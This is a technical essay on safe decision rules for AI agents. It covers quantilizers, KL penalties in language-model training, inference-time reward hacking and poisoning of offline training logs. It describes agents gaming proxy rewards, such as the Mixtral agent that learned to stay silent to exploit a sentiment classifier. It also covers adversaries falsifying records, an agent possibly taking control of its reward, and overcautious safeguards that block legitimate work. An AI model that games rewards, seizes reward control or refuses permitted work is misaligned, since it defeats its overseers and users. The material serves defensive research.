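The most direct test of a penalty is to count how often an estimate exceeds the true value by more than the penalty. If the errors are normally distributed and the penalty is three true standard deviations, this should happen for about one action in 740. If the agent reports half the true standard deviation, the penalty shrinks to 1.5 true standard deviations, and the rate rises to about one in 15. In a controlled trial of 100 barely tested actions, we would then expect about seven such cases, whereas a valid penalty would probably produce none.

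Testing the penalty on a held-out part of the log is cheaper than running a trial, but it covers only actions that people took. A penalty can pass this test and still be far too small for the unfamiliar actions it is meant to discourage. Trying different penalties in the real environment and keeping the best one works, but Buckman and colleagues object that it uses the interaction that offline learning is supposed to avoid. Benchmark scores from agents tuned this way may therefore overstate what an operator with only a log can achieve.

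Steier recommends estimating how well the log covers a proposed policy and not deploying it if coverage is poor. The operator can instead calculate a range for the policy's value and wait for more data. To check whether a linear model suits the problem, Steier suggests fitting values on data from random behaviour and seeing whether the one-step errors on held-out data grow with the length of the task. If they do, the operator needs a better model, because a penalty calculated from the wrong model may not cover that model's errors. Steier lists offline learning with a misspecified model among the field's open problems, since existing guarantees apply only when the model class contains the correct answer.

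## Choosing the base distribution for a quantilizer

Unlike a pessimistic learner, a quantilizer doesn't need an error bar for each action's estimated value, because it limits how often it takes the action instead of correcting the estimate. The protection comes entirely from the base distribution, which is an estimate of what trusted people do, so the guarantee is only as good as that estimate.

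### The guarantee with an estimated base

Suppose the machine's trusted operators disable its alarm on one day in 10,000. If harm is scored from 0 to 1, with disabling the alarm scored as 1 and everything else as 0, the operators' average harm is 0.0001 per day.

A quantilizer discards the lower-scoring actions and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Since harm is never negative, expected harm also grows by a factor of at most 1/q. With q = 0.01, the agent disables the alarm on at most one day in 100. It reaches that limit if disabling the alarm has the highest score, as it might if the alarm often stops production.

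According to MIRI's summary, Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on expected harm. If the designer doesn't know which action is harmful, all the harm could come from the action whose probability the agent has multiplied most relative to the base distribution. The designer therefore has to cap that factor, and the agent gets the highest expected score under the cap by multiplying the probabilities of the best-scoring actions by the full factor allowed.

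If the agent has only an estimate of the base distribution, at total variation distance d from the trusted one, average harm under the estimate can be up to d higher. The bound on the quantilizer's average harm then becomes (trusted harm + d)/q.

| q | Base exactly right | d = 0.001 | d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 11% | No guarantee |

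With q = 0.01, an error of d = 0.001 raises the bound from 1 per cent to 11 per cent. Once d reaches q, the best-scoring fraction could consist entirely of actions the operators never take.

Sampling noise is less dangerous than this bound suggests. If the agent draws directly from a record of the operators' actions, each harmful action appears in the record at its true rate on average, so expected harm, averaged over possible records, stays within the original bound. Tampering and systematic bias are more dangerous. If an adversary replaces one entry in 1,000 with a harmful action that scores highest, a 0.01-quantilizer will take that action 10 per cent of the time. A model that fills gaps in the record by guessing can cause the same problem without an adversary.

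An auditor can get a tighter bound by finding the largest factor r by which the estimate overstates any action's probability. Expected harm is then at most r times the original bound. If the estimate at most doubles any probability, the bound for q = 0.01 is 2 per cent, whatever d is. But r depends on the rarest actions, for which there is the least data.

The bound also covers only one decision at a time. Suppose an accident requires three independent mistakes, and the operators make each one once in 1,000 attempts. They have an accident once in a billion attempts, but an agent that quantilizes each step with q = 0.01 could have one in every 1,000. Carey avoids this by treating a policy for the whole task as one action, so the base distribution has to be over whole policies.

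### When the score leaves out something good

Carey divides an action's true value into a proxy reward, which the agent can calculate, and a hidden reward, which it can't, and assumes that the demonstrators' average hidden reward is at least −k. If hidden rewards are never positive, the proxy never underrates an action, and a quantilizer has the best available guarantee. Its average true value is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q.

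This fails if the proxy can also underrate actions. Suppose the proxy measures only output, and the operators inspect the machine on one day in ten. An inspection lowers that day's output but raises the hidden reward by 90 points. On each of the other days, wear reduces it by 10 points, so the operators' hidden reward averages zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 never inspects the machine, because inspection days have the lowest output, so it loses 10 points of hidden reward every day.

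If the proxy can underrate an action by up to c, the guarantee falls by a further (1 − q)c/q. When hidden benefits are unlimited but hidden losses are limited, either pure optimisation or pure imitation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. When both are unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Before using a quantilizer, an auditor should ask what useful things the operators do that the proxy does not measure.

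Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that an optimiser could exploit.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | What the optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

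The quantilizers beat the optimisers on all three tasks, but they did not consistently beat an agent that imitated all the demonstrations. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation, but those with a larger q were not substantially better. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

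Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks that meets the condition for the guarantee, so in theory quantilizers should do best there. Carey notes that the agents only approximated the exact quantilizer. Small samples may be part of the reason, since the best 1 per cent of the demonstrations is about 38 episodes in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball.

### KL penalties

Developers of language models use a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving far from a base model. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) states that all the leading language models at the time were trained this way.

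The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which is the sum over actions of P(a) × ln[P(a)/B(a)], where P is the agent's distribution and B is the base. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from its base.

The reverse does not hold, because a KL limit restricts the average of these log ratios, not the ratio for each action. Under a KL limit of 4.6 nats, an agent could take an action with a base probability of one in a million 38 per cent of the time. The quantilizer could take it at most 0.01 per cent of the time.

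A KL limit rules out any action to which the base gives zero probability, since the divergence would be infinite. A limit of 0.01 on total variation distance, by contrast, would let the agent take such an action one time in a hundred. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even if the base is perfectly trustworthy.

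### Why an imitator is not the person it imitates

In language models, the base is a model trained to predict what people write, and an agent can be close to this imitator but far from the people it imitates. Training penalises the imitator heavily for ruling out something people do, but only slightly for allowing something they never do. Suppose a person never disables the alarm and the imitator gives this a probability of 0.001. In the direction that training measures, the imitator is only 0.001 nats from the person. An agent that copies the imitator exactly is zero nats from it, but infinitely far from the person, because it sometimes disables the alarm.

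Cohen and colleagues show that the gap can be large in new situations, even for an ideal imitator. Their imitator considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any event that has never happened, and any explanation of the person's behaviour that fits the data so far.
2. Change the explanation so that the person behaves as before until the event, then pursues the agent's reward as effectively as possible. The changed version fits the data equally well.
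3. The data cannot lower its weight relative to the original, so its only disadvantage is a longer program. If it needs L extra bits, its relative weight is at least 2^(−L).
4. Once the event happens, the agent can follow the changed version at a total cost of at most L bits, or about 0.69L nats, however long it then acts.

If the addition takes 30 bits, for example, a budget of 21 nats is enough. The agent can also imitate the base distribution until the event happens, which uses none of the budget.

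More demonstrations help very little. As they accumulate, the simplest event that has not yet occurred becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Their theorem shows that some policy earns near-maximal reward while diverging little from the base distribution, which is a safety problem only if such policies are harmful. They argue that harm is plausible with a capable agent, which might get the most reward by taking control of how people assign it.

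#### The Mixtral experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real model behaves similarly by training an agent to play a teacher in written conversations. The base model of Mixtral, a large language model, wrote the student's replies and also served as the agent's base distribution. After each reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive an automatic sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words), over which the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

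With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. It used most of its budget at the start of the conversation, because the base model predicted more silence once both sides had fallen silent. With 10 nats, the agent adopted the same strategy but maintained it less reliably.

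Cohen and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model v. 20-nat agent | 88.7% v. 11.3% | 96.0% v. 4.0% |
| Base model v. 10-nat agent | 84.7% v. 15.3% | 71.0% v. 29.0% |
| 10-nat agent v. 20-nat agent | 82.3% v. 17.7% | 85.7% v. 14.3% |

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who was trying to talk. They conclude that the agent was probably more than 10 nats from real teachers, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the base model that imitated them.

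When Cohen and colleagues doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens but kept the total KL budget the same, empty responses were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They therefore advise developers to track the total KL divergence, not the average per token.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent did exploit a simple behaviour, silence, that the imitator had not ruled out. But in the theorem the behaviour is simple because it earns the most reward, and that is not why silence is simple. The researchers also discarded one of the four 10-nat agents because it had learned to get much less reward than the others, so the results show what a well-trained agent does but not how reliably training produces one. The agent's failure was to teach badly, and Cohen and colleagues say current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

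### A base that is too narrow

An imitator can also be overconfident and rule out things that people do. Suppose the trusted operators set the machine's load by hand, their choices are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the score rises steadily with the load. The table shows the average load each agent chooses if the imitator gets the standard deviation wrong. I set the KL penalty so that the agent adds 10 to the load when the base is correct.

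| Estimated standard deviation | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.3 | 52.5 |
| 10 (correct) | 76.7 | 60.0 |
| 20 | 103.3 | 90.0 |

The quantilizer's increase is proportional to the standard deviation, while the increase under a KL penalty is proportional to its square. Doubling the standard deviation therefore quadruples the KL agent's increase, which raises the load to a level that the operators exceed about three times in 100,000.

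The narrow base can block a rare action that safety requires, even though it seems like the safer mistake. Suppose an emergency requires a load of 20 or less, which the operators choose about once in 740 decisions. Moving the average load from 50 to 20 requires a divergence of 4.5 nats from the correct base but 18 from the narrow one, so an agent limited to 10 nats could not make this change with the narrow base.

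The total variation distance d is 0.32 for both errors, far too large for the bound (trusted harm + d)/q to be useful. The ratio r distinguishes them, because the narrow base at most doubles the probability of any range of loads, while the wide base can overstate the probability of extreme loads without limit.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the usual imitator with a pessimistic one from earlier work by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of models that explain the demonstrations reasonably well, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall.

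| | Hedged | Bold | Disable alarm | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | – |
| Second model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | – |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.345 | 0.005 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.11 |

An ordinary imitator that weights the two models equally averages their probabilities. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that uses this imitator as its base distribution could disable the alarm half the time, while one that uses the pessimistic imitator would never disable it.

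If the set contains the true model of the person, the pessimistic imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the person does, so any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person. The quantilizer's original bound also holds again, because r is at most 1 and the term for d disappears.

Like an overconfident imitator, the pessimistic imitator understates many probabilities, but it assigns the missing probability to asking for help. In the emergency above, it would ask the operator a question instead of confidently giving a wrong setting, provided someone could answer in time.

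The imitator asks for help less often as it learns. The earlier work proved that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, over all time steps, is finite. This bound is weak in practice, because even if the sum were 1, the imitator could still ask with a probability of 1 per cent at each of a million steps.

Cohen and colleagues could not test the pessimistic imitator because nobody knows how to compute it efficiently. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to recommend one unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant explanation. They also note that staying close to human behaviour may keep a very capable agent from doing as well as it could, and that their theorem on novel situations concerns an idealised imitator that no one can build.

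### How hard to optimise within the base

Even with a perfect base, the operator has to decide how much the score should influence the choice. In best-of-N sampling, a common method for language models, the operator does this by choosing N. The method draws N responses from the base and returns the one with the highest score. No response becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the base, so the harm bound is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

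Suppose the 1 per cent of responses with the highest scores are useless and score highly because of errors in the reward model. The next 19 per cent are good, and the rest are bad.

| N | Best-of-N: good responses | Quantilizer with q = 1/N: good responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 5 | 62% | 95% |
| 15 | 82% | 85% |
| 100 | 37% | 0% |
| 512 | 0.6% | 0% |

Both methods improve at first and then fail. The quantilizer does better than best-of-N in the middle rows because it draws evenly from the top fraction, but it fails completely once q is as small as the share of exploits.

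#### Large errors in the score

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a score's errors are heavy-tailed, an agent can get an enormous score with almost no KL divergence from the base distribution and without doing anything more useful. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of a huge error falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Raising the share of responses with errors above 1,000 to 1 per cent adds at least 10 points to the average score and requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the share with errors above 100,000 to 0.01 per cent also adds at least 10 points, but requires only 0.0024 nats. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), each change would require about 10 nats.

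Kwa and colleagues also studied an agent that chooses at random among actions above a score threshold, as a quantilizer does. If errors are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail, the average true value of the chosen actions eventually falls back to the base distribution's average as the threshold rises. A very small q then increases the possible harm for no benefit. If the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, average true value keeps rising with the threshold.

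They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found light tails, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would score unusually highly. An agent that used the best example 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the base distribution by 13 nats and raise its average score by about 0.02. These results are somewhat reassuring about those two models, but the search could cover only a tiny part of the possible texts.

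Light-tailed errors are not enough if the errors depend on true value. For instance, if only mediocre responses have noisy scores, the highest scores will all belong to mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence of this kind explains why heavy optimisation reduced true performance in earlier experiments.

#### Evidence from best-of-N sampling

More recent experiments have found the same rise and fall. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter language model. They compared ordinary best-of-N with a version that subtracted a penalty for unfamiliar responses. They measured unfamiliarity as the prediction error of a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the highest accuracy at any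 N, and then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, picking the most familiar-looking response and ignoring the reward model worked best. The penalty still worked there, although the network was trained only on GSM8K. Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000 and the penalty moved it to 996th, but that answer also did not follow the required format.

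Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the loss from reward errors in best-of-N sampling can grow with the square root of N. With their alternative, inference-time pessimism, performance never drops below a fixed level as N grows. This method makes a response more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. A KL penalty makes a response exponentially more likely as its score rises, and Huang and colleagues note that this can fall short of the best possible guarantee at any penalty strength.

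The practical gains were smaller. With 8,192 attempts per GSM8K problem and the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N made a language model 5.6 per cent less accurate than its base, while the pessimistic method left accuracy about the same. With the largest reward model, best-of-N improved accuracy by 13.1 per cent and the pessimistic method by 12.4 per cent. Many of the differences across the tests were not statistically significant, even with the best penalty strength chosen for each test.

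These results support the concern that staying close to a base doesn't protect an agent from a flawed score. At N = 512, best-of-N is only about 5 nats from its base, half of Cohen and colleagues' smaller budget, yet accuracy on BigBench-Hard collapsed. The results also suggest that a better reward model or a simple penalty can prevent much of the damage. They provide little evidence about novel situations or faulty imitation, because the researchers judged the answers by whether they were correct, not by whether a trusted person might have given them.

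An operator who can measure true quality on a sample of responses can search directly for the best N in best-of-N sampling. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that, under fairly general conditions, as N grows, average true reward either moves in one direction or has a single turning point. Their algorithm estimates the turning point from responses with both proxy and true scores. If the proxy is always at odds with true quality, it is best to sample from the base distribution and ignore the proxy score.

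The sample also has to be large enough to reveal rare harms. If the base distribution produces a harmful response once in 10,000 times, a sample of 1,000 responses has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, but best-of-100 could produce it almost once in 100 times.

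## Checking whether an adversary can exploit the caution

An outsider can exploit a cautious agent in two ways. They can make a danger look smaller so that the safeguard doesn't activate, which can lead to an accident. They can also make a harmless option look dangerous so that the agent retreats to its fallback action. This wastes the resources the fallback uses and could benefit a competitor or anyone else who wants to obstruct the agent.

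For either kind of attack, an auditor needs to know which inputs an outsider can influence, how small a change would switch the rule's choice, and how large a loss the resulting action would cause. Suppose the machine's log covers 900 normal days, 90 strained days and 10 failures, and an outsider can alter its records. The table gives the fewest records the outsider must alter to switch each rule's choice.

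| Rule | Choice on the true log | Changes needed for a bolder choice | Changes needed for a more cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Bold | – | 27 (Hedged) |
| CVaR, α = 0.10 | Hedged | 61 (Bold) | 3 (Safe) |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | Safe | 4 (Hedged) | – |
| Mixed rule, ε = 0.1 | Hedged | 10 (Bold) | 116 (Safe) |
| Maximin, states taken from the log | Safe | 10 (Hedged) | – |

With α = 0.10, three false failures switch CVaR from Hedged to Safe, which loses 36.4 points a day at the true failure rate. Switching expected utility from Bold to Hedged takes 27 false failures and loses 11.3 points a day. Each false record therefore does about 29 times as much damage under CVaR. The mixed rule is the hardest to push toward caution, but hiding all ten failures removes failure from its list of states and switches it directly to Bold. An analyst can prevent this by writing the list by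 hand.

### Why an error bar misses false records

A pessimistic learner distrusts actions with little data, but false records can still mislead it, because its penalty usually depends on the number of records, whether true or false. In the earlier log of 16 Bold days and 2,500 Hedged days, the penalised value was about 71 for Bold and 74 for Hedged. If someone changes the one strained Bold day to a normal day, Bold's average rises to 100 and its penalised value to 75, so one false record in 2,516 is enough to make the agent pick Bold.

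Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no learner can fully avoid this problem. An adversary who can replace a fraction ε of the log will target the combinations of state and action with the least data. If the log covers 100 combinations equally, replacing 0.1 per cent of it can falsify a tenth of the records for one combination. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this can shift that combination's average reward by up to 0.1. The unavoidable worst-case loss is proportional to ε, the number of steps and the number of combinations (or, in a linear model, the number of features). With 1 per cent of the records false and 100 features, no useful worst-case guarantee is possible, and collecting more data of the same quality doesn't help.

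Their own algorithm limits the damage by fitting values with outlier-resistant regression and adding a term proportional to √ε to the penalty. The operator has to supply ε, the fraction of the log an adversary could have replaced, because it may be impossible to infer from the data. Suppose 1 per cent of a log concerns action A, with a reward of 1 every time, and the rest concerns action B, with an average reward of 0.5. A is better if the log is clean, but it might be worthless if an adversary could have replaced 1 per cent of the records. A learner that does well on clean logs has to pick A, and it loses an average reward of 0.5 if the records for A are fake. The operator can only estimate ε from information outside the log, for instance by counting the records handled by people whose work nobody checks.

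Later work has extended the theory. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, 2023) gives uncertain records less weight, and the resulting loss from corruption matches the known lower limit for linear problems. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) covers human preference data in which someone has falsified a share of the comparisons. It builds a confidence set of reward models and learns the policy that performs best under the worst-case model in that set.

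### How much return corrupted data costs

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) make the most direct comparison of learners in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*. They corrupted 30 per cent of the transitions in logs from three simulated robots, altering observations, actions, rewards or next states, then tested the trained agents in a clean environment. The losses below are relative to each method's score when trained on a clean log.

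| Method | Score, random corruption | Loss | Score, adversarial corruption | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 23.7 | 0.4% | 20.5 | 13.4% |
| MSG | 17.0 | 61.5% | 13.7 | 69.9% |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 68.5% | 21.7 | 71.2% |
| CQL | 35.5 | 42.3% | 26.6 | 66.8% |
| IQL | 43.6 | 31.2% | 33.1 | 46.0% |
| RIQL (IQL with defences) | 60.0 | 17.0% | 56.2 | 22.0% |

Two pessimistic ensembles, EDAC and MSG (the one with independent targets that did so well in the mazes), were already highly sensitive when only 10 per cent of the observations, rewards or next states were false. Imitation lost the least, but it started from a low score, and CQL still scored higher after losing far more. IQL imitates the logged actions while giving more weight to those with higher estimated values, and Yang and colleagues attribute its resilience mainly to that imitation.

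They also separately tested one pessimistic device, IQL's normal practice of training two value networks and using the lower estimate. This helped against most kinds of corruption, because the two estimates tend to differ more on false records, so using the lower one penalises those records. It did harm when the next states were false, because the errors then had heavy tails and repeatedly taking the lower estimate drove the values down without limit. RIQL replaces the minimum with a less extreme quantile of several estimates and limits the influence of very large errors. On the hopping robot with randomly corrupted next states, IQL scored 1.3 and RIQL scored 51.5.

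Another defence is to repair the log before training. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, trained two diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise. One finds suspicious records and the other corrects them. With 30 per cent random corruption of states, actions and rewards, the repairs raised CQL's average score from 0.9 to 10.2 and IQL's from 19.0 to 34.0. These averages include logs cut to 10 or 1 per cent of their original size, so the low scores partly reflect a shortage of data. Deleting the false records instead did not fully restore performance, even with a perfect filter, because it broke up the sequences of events.

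RDT, a method from *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), had the best scores in that test, with 51.8 before the repairs and 55.7 after them. It predicts the next action from the preceding events and a target reward. It never estimates the value of each action, so it has no values to penalise.

The adversarial tests probably understate what a determined adversary could do. In the ADG experiments, IQL scored 33.6 under adversarial corruption of all three elements, much better than its 19.0 under random corruption. The simulated adversary chose changes that lowered the estimates of a separate, previously trained value function, and those changes may not be the worst ones for IQL.

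Some reported gains are also uneven. In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) changed only the optimiser, so that training favours solutions that still work well when the network's weights change slightly. Under adversarial corruption, IQL's average score rose from 22.45 to 36.03, but about four fifths of that gain came from the hopping robot. RIQL's average rose from 38.20 to 40.09, but its score fell in three of the six settings. The abstract's claim of consistent and significant improvement is too strong for results this uneven, with only three random seeds per setting.

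Other results also show partial recovery. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) gives less weight to records whose actions have no distinctive consequences. Under several combined kinds of corruption, ordinary fine-tuning lost 12.9 percentage points on one set of tasks and 17.8 on another, while reweighting lost 6.8 and 9.8, a little over half as much. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaced between 20 and 40 per cent of logged actions with random ones. In its maze task, the older method ReBRAC did better at the milder levels and the new method did better at 40 per cent, so an operator who tests at only one level could choose the wrong learner.

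#### Guarantees against any attack

All these defences might fail against an untried attack. A certified defence instead guarantees a limit on the damage from any attack up to a stated size. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that adds noise during training so that no small group of records can have much influence on the result. If altering such a group can change the probability of any training result by at most a factor of two, the expected reward can fall by at most half.

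In the game Freeway, this method guarantees at least half the reward even when up to 7.17 per cent of the recorded games (about 70 of 976) are poisoned. In Breakout the figure is 2.05 per cent. For an earlier method it was less than 0.01 per cent in both games, though that method certifies particular short runs of a game rather than the average reward.

The noise reduces the score even when nobody attacks. For one learner, the strongest setting lowered the clean score from 20.1 to 16.0 in Freeway and from 385.4 to 268.4 in Breakout. In Breakout it also raised the number of poisoned games that a typical action could withstand from about 3 at the weakest setting to about 17. An operator who thinks tampering is unlikely may reasonably decide that this protection isn't worth losing 30 per cent of the score.

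### Provoking a retreat

An adversary can exploit the agent's caution without corrupting a log, by setting off false alarms. Suppose the machine normally runs at Hedged, and the agent switches to Safe for the day whenever an alarm sounds. The alarm catches every failure, so it saves 140 points on one day in a hundred, or 1.4 points a day on average. Each false alarm loses about 38 points. If the adversary can set off the alarm on more than 3.7 per cent of days, the operator would do better to disconnect it.

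The agent is much harder to exploit if the first response to an alarm loses fewer points. If the operator can check each alarm at a loss of 5 points, using a source the outsider can't influence, the alarm remains worthwhile until false alarms occur on 27 per cent of days.

If a rule learns from a record, one false alarm can keep the agent cautious for a long time. The agent with the 95 per cent confidence limit moves to Bold after 80 days without a failure, but needs 127 days if there has been one. A false failure report on the 80th day therefore keeps it at Hedged for another 47 days, and it loses about 530 points.

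Caution can stop a robot from moving even when there is no adversary. In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot in a crowd finds every path unsafe. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes the problem partly to overly conservative predictions that together block every movement. For example, if three people walk side by side, evenly spaced across a six-metre corridor, and the robot allows for each being up to a metre either side of their predicted position, no gap remains. *Frozone* (2020) describes a robot that could halt or oscillate indefinitely in this situation.

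Better forecasts alone do not solve the problem. A robot that knew exactly where everyone intended to walk could still find no gap, because it would not account for people stepping aside. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes one remedy, which is to assume that people and the robot cooperate to make room for each other. *Frozone* notes that without such cooperation, freezing is hard to avoid completely in dense crowds. This remedy is weakest against deliberate obstruction, because someone who wants to block the robot will not cooperate.

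People can also learn to rely on a machine's caution. Adam Millard-Ball argued in 2018 that pedestrians could take advantage of driverless cars by stepping into the road, knowing that a cautious car would stop. This tactic can work even if the car doesn't use a worst-case rule. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as stopping, a car that maximises expected utility will stop whenever the chance of a collision is above one in 10,000. Making the car less willing to stop would be a dangerous way to discourage pedestrians, so a fine or a barrier is probably better.

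Adversaries can also exploit the caution of software safeguards. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) shows that attackers can trigger false alarms that make a language model's safeguards block legitimate users' requests. An auditor who measures only how many harmful requests a safeguard catches would miss this attack.

### Creating ambiguity on purpose

An adversary may be able to exploit the agent's caution without giving it false information. Suppose the agent knows that the machine fails on 1 per cent of days, and a supplier installs a light that shows one of ten colours, each on a tenth of days. Nobody explains what the colours mean. As with the untested vibration sensor, the failure probability on a day of any one colour could be anything from 0 to 0.10. An agent that updates its whole probability set before applying maxmin expected utility therefore picks Hedged every day.

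The agent gives up 11.3 points every day because of the light, even though the light may be entirely random and the agent knew the overall failure rate exactly. With thirty colours, the upper limit rises to 0.30, and the agent picks Safe every day, losing 47.7 points.

Economists have studied how far a designer can profit from such tactics. In *Mechanism Design With Ambiguous Communication Devices*, Bose and Renou (2014) consider a designer who communicates with people through a deliberately ambiguous intermediary. This can produce outcomes that would otherwise be impossible because someone acting on their prior beliefs would have an incentive to misreport what they know. A 2011 working version shows that a monopolist can use the method to take the buyers' entire gain from trade, even if there was no ambiguity beforehand. *The design of ambiguous mechanisms* (Di Tillio, Kos and Messner, 2017)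 also studies designers who face ambiguity-averse people.

The designer's gain need not be a loss for everyone else. *Bilateral Bargaining in an Ambiguous Environment* (Bose and Mutuswami, 2012) examines a buyer and a seller who are each slightly unsure how likely the other is to place a high or low value on the item. A designer can use that ambiguity to bring about almost every trade that would benefit both.

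Whether the tactic works depends on how the agent updates. The economist Sophie Bade shows that if ambiguity-averse players always carry out their original plans, their games have the same equilibria as games between players with ordinary probabilities. In the machine example, an agent that planned before seeing the light would choose Bold for every colour, because that guarantees 87.7. In *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024) work out the best ambiguous message for a sender who wants to persuade such a receiver. An auditor should therefore test the decision rule together with its updating procedure.

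### Choices that reverse over time

An agent whose later choices conflict with its plans can lose money with certainty. Suppose an urn holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent has a bet that pays 10 points if the ball is black or yellow. There might be no yellow balls, so the bet has a minimum expected value of 3.3. The same bet on red or yellow has an expected value of 6.7 whatever the proportion, so the agent pays 1 point to swap.

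The outsider then draws a ball and reveals whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent's bet can pay only on red. There might be no red balls, so the bet's minimum expected value is 0, while a bet on black is worth at least 3.3. The agent therefore pays another point to swap back. Compared with keeping its first bet, the agent ends up 1 point worse off if the ball is yellow and 2 points worse off if it isn't.

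An agent that looks ahead can avoid this loss by foreseeing the second swap and refusing the first. But it might also refuse free information, because seeing it would lead the agent to depart from its plan. The agent with the coloured light would give up as much as 11.3 points a day to avoid seeing the light.

Alternatively, the agent can commit to its plan, but its choices then depend on options it no longer has. Suppose the agent learns that the ball is not yellow and has to choose between a bet on black and a bet on red. Its original plan was to bet on red if it had paid for an extra prize on yellow, and on black if it hadn't. Its choice therefore depends on that earlier purchase, even though it can't recover the payment or win the yellow prize.

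Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, consider such consequences absurd. They argue that a rational person who understood these consequences would give up the preferences that led to them. They criticize maxmin expected utility and similar models but do not comment on minimax regret.

Siniscalchi agrees in his reply, *Two out of three ain't bad*, that an agent that doesn't look ahead is irrational, because it can get an outcome that is worse in every state. But he defends the other two approaches. An agent can have any two of three things: complete freedom in its attitude to ambiguity, choices that depend only on what is still possible, and choices that always match its original plan. He argues that an agent refuses information so that it can keep to its plan, and that information still has positive value in itself. Another approach limits which probability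 sets the agent may use, so that fewer conflicts arise.

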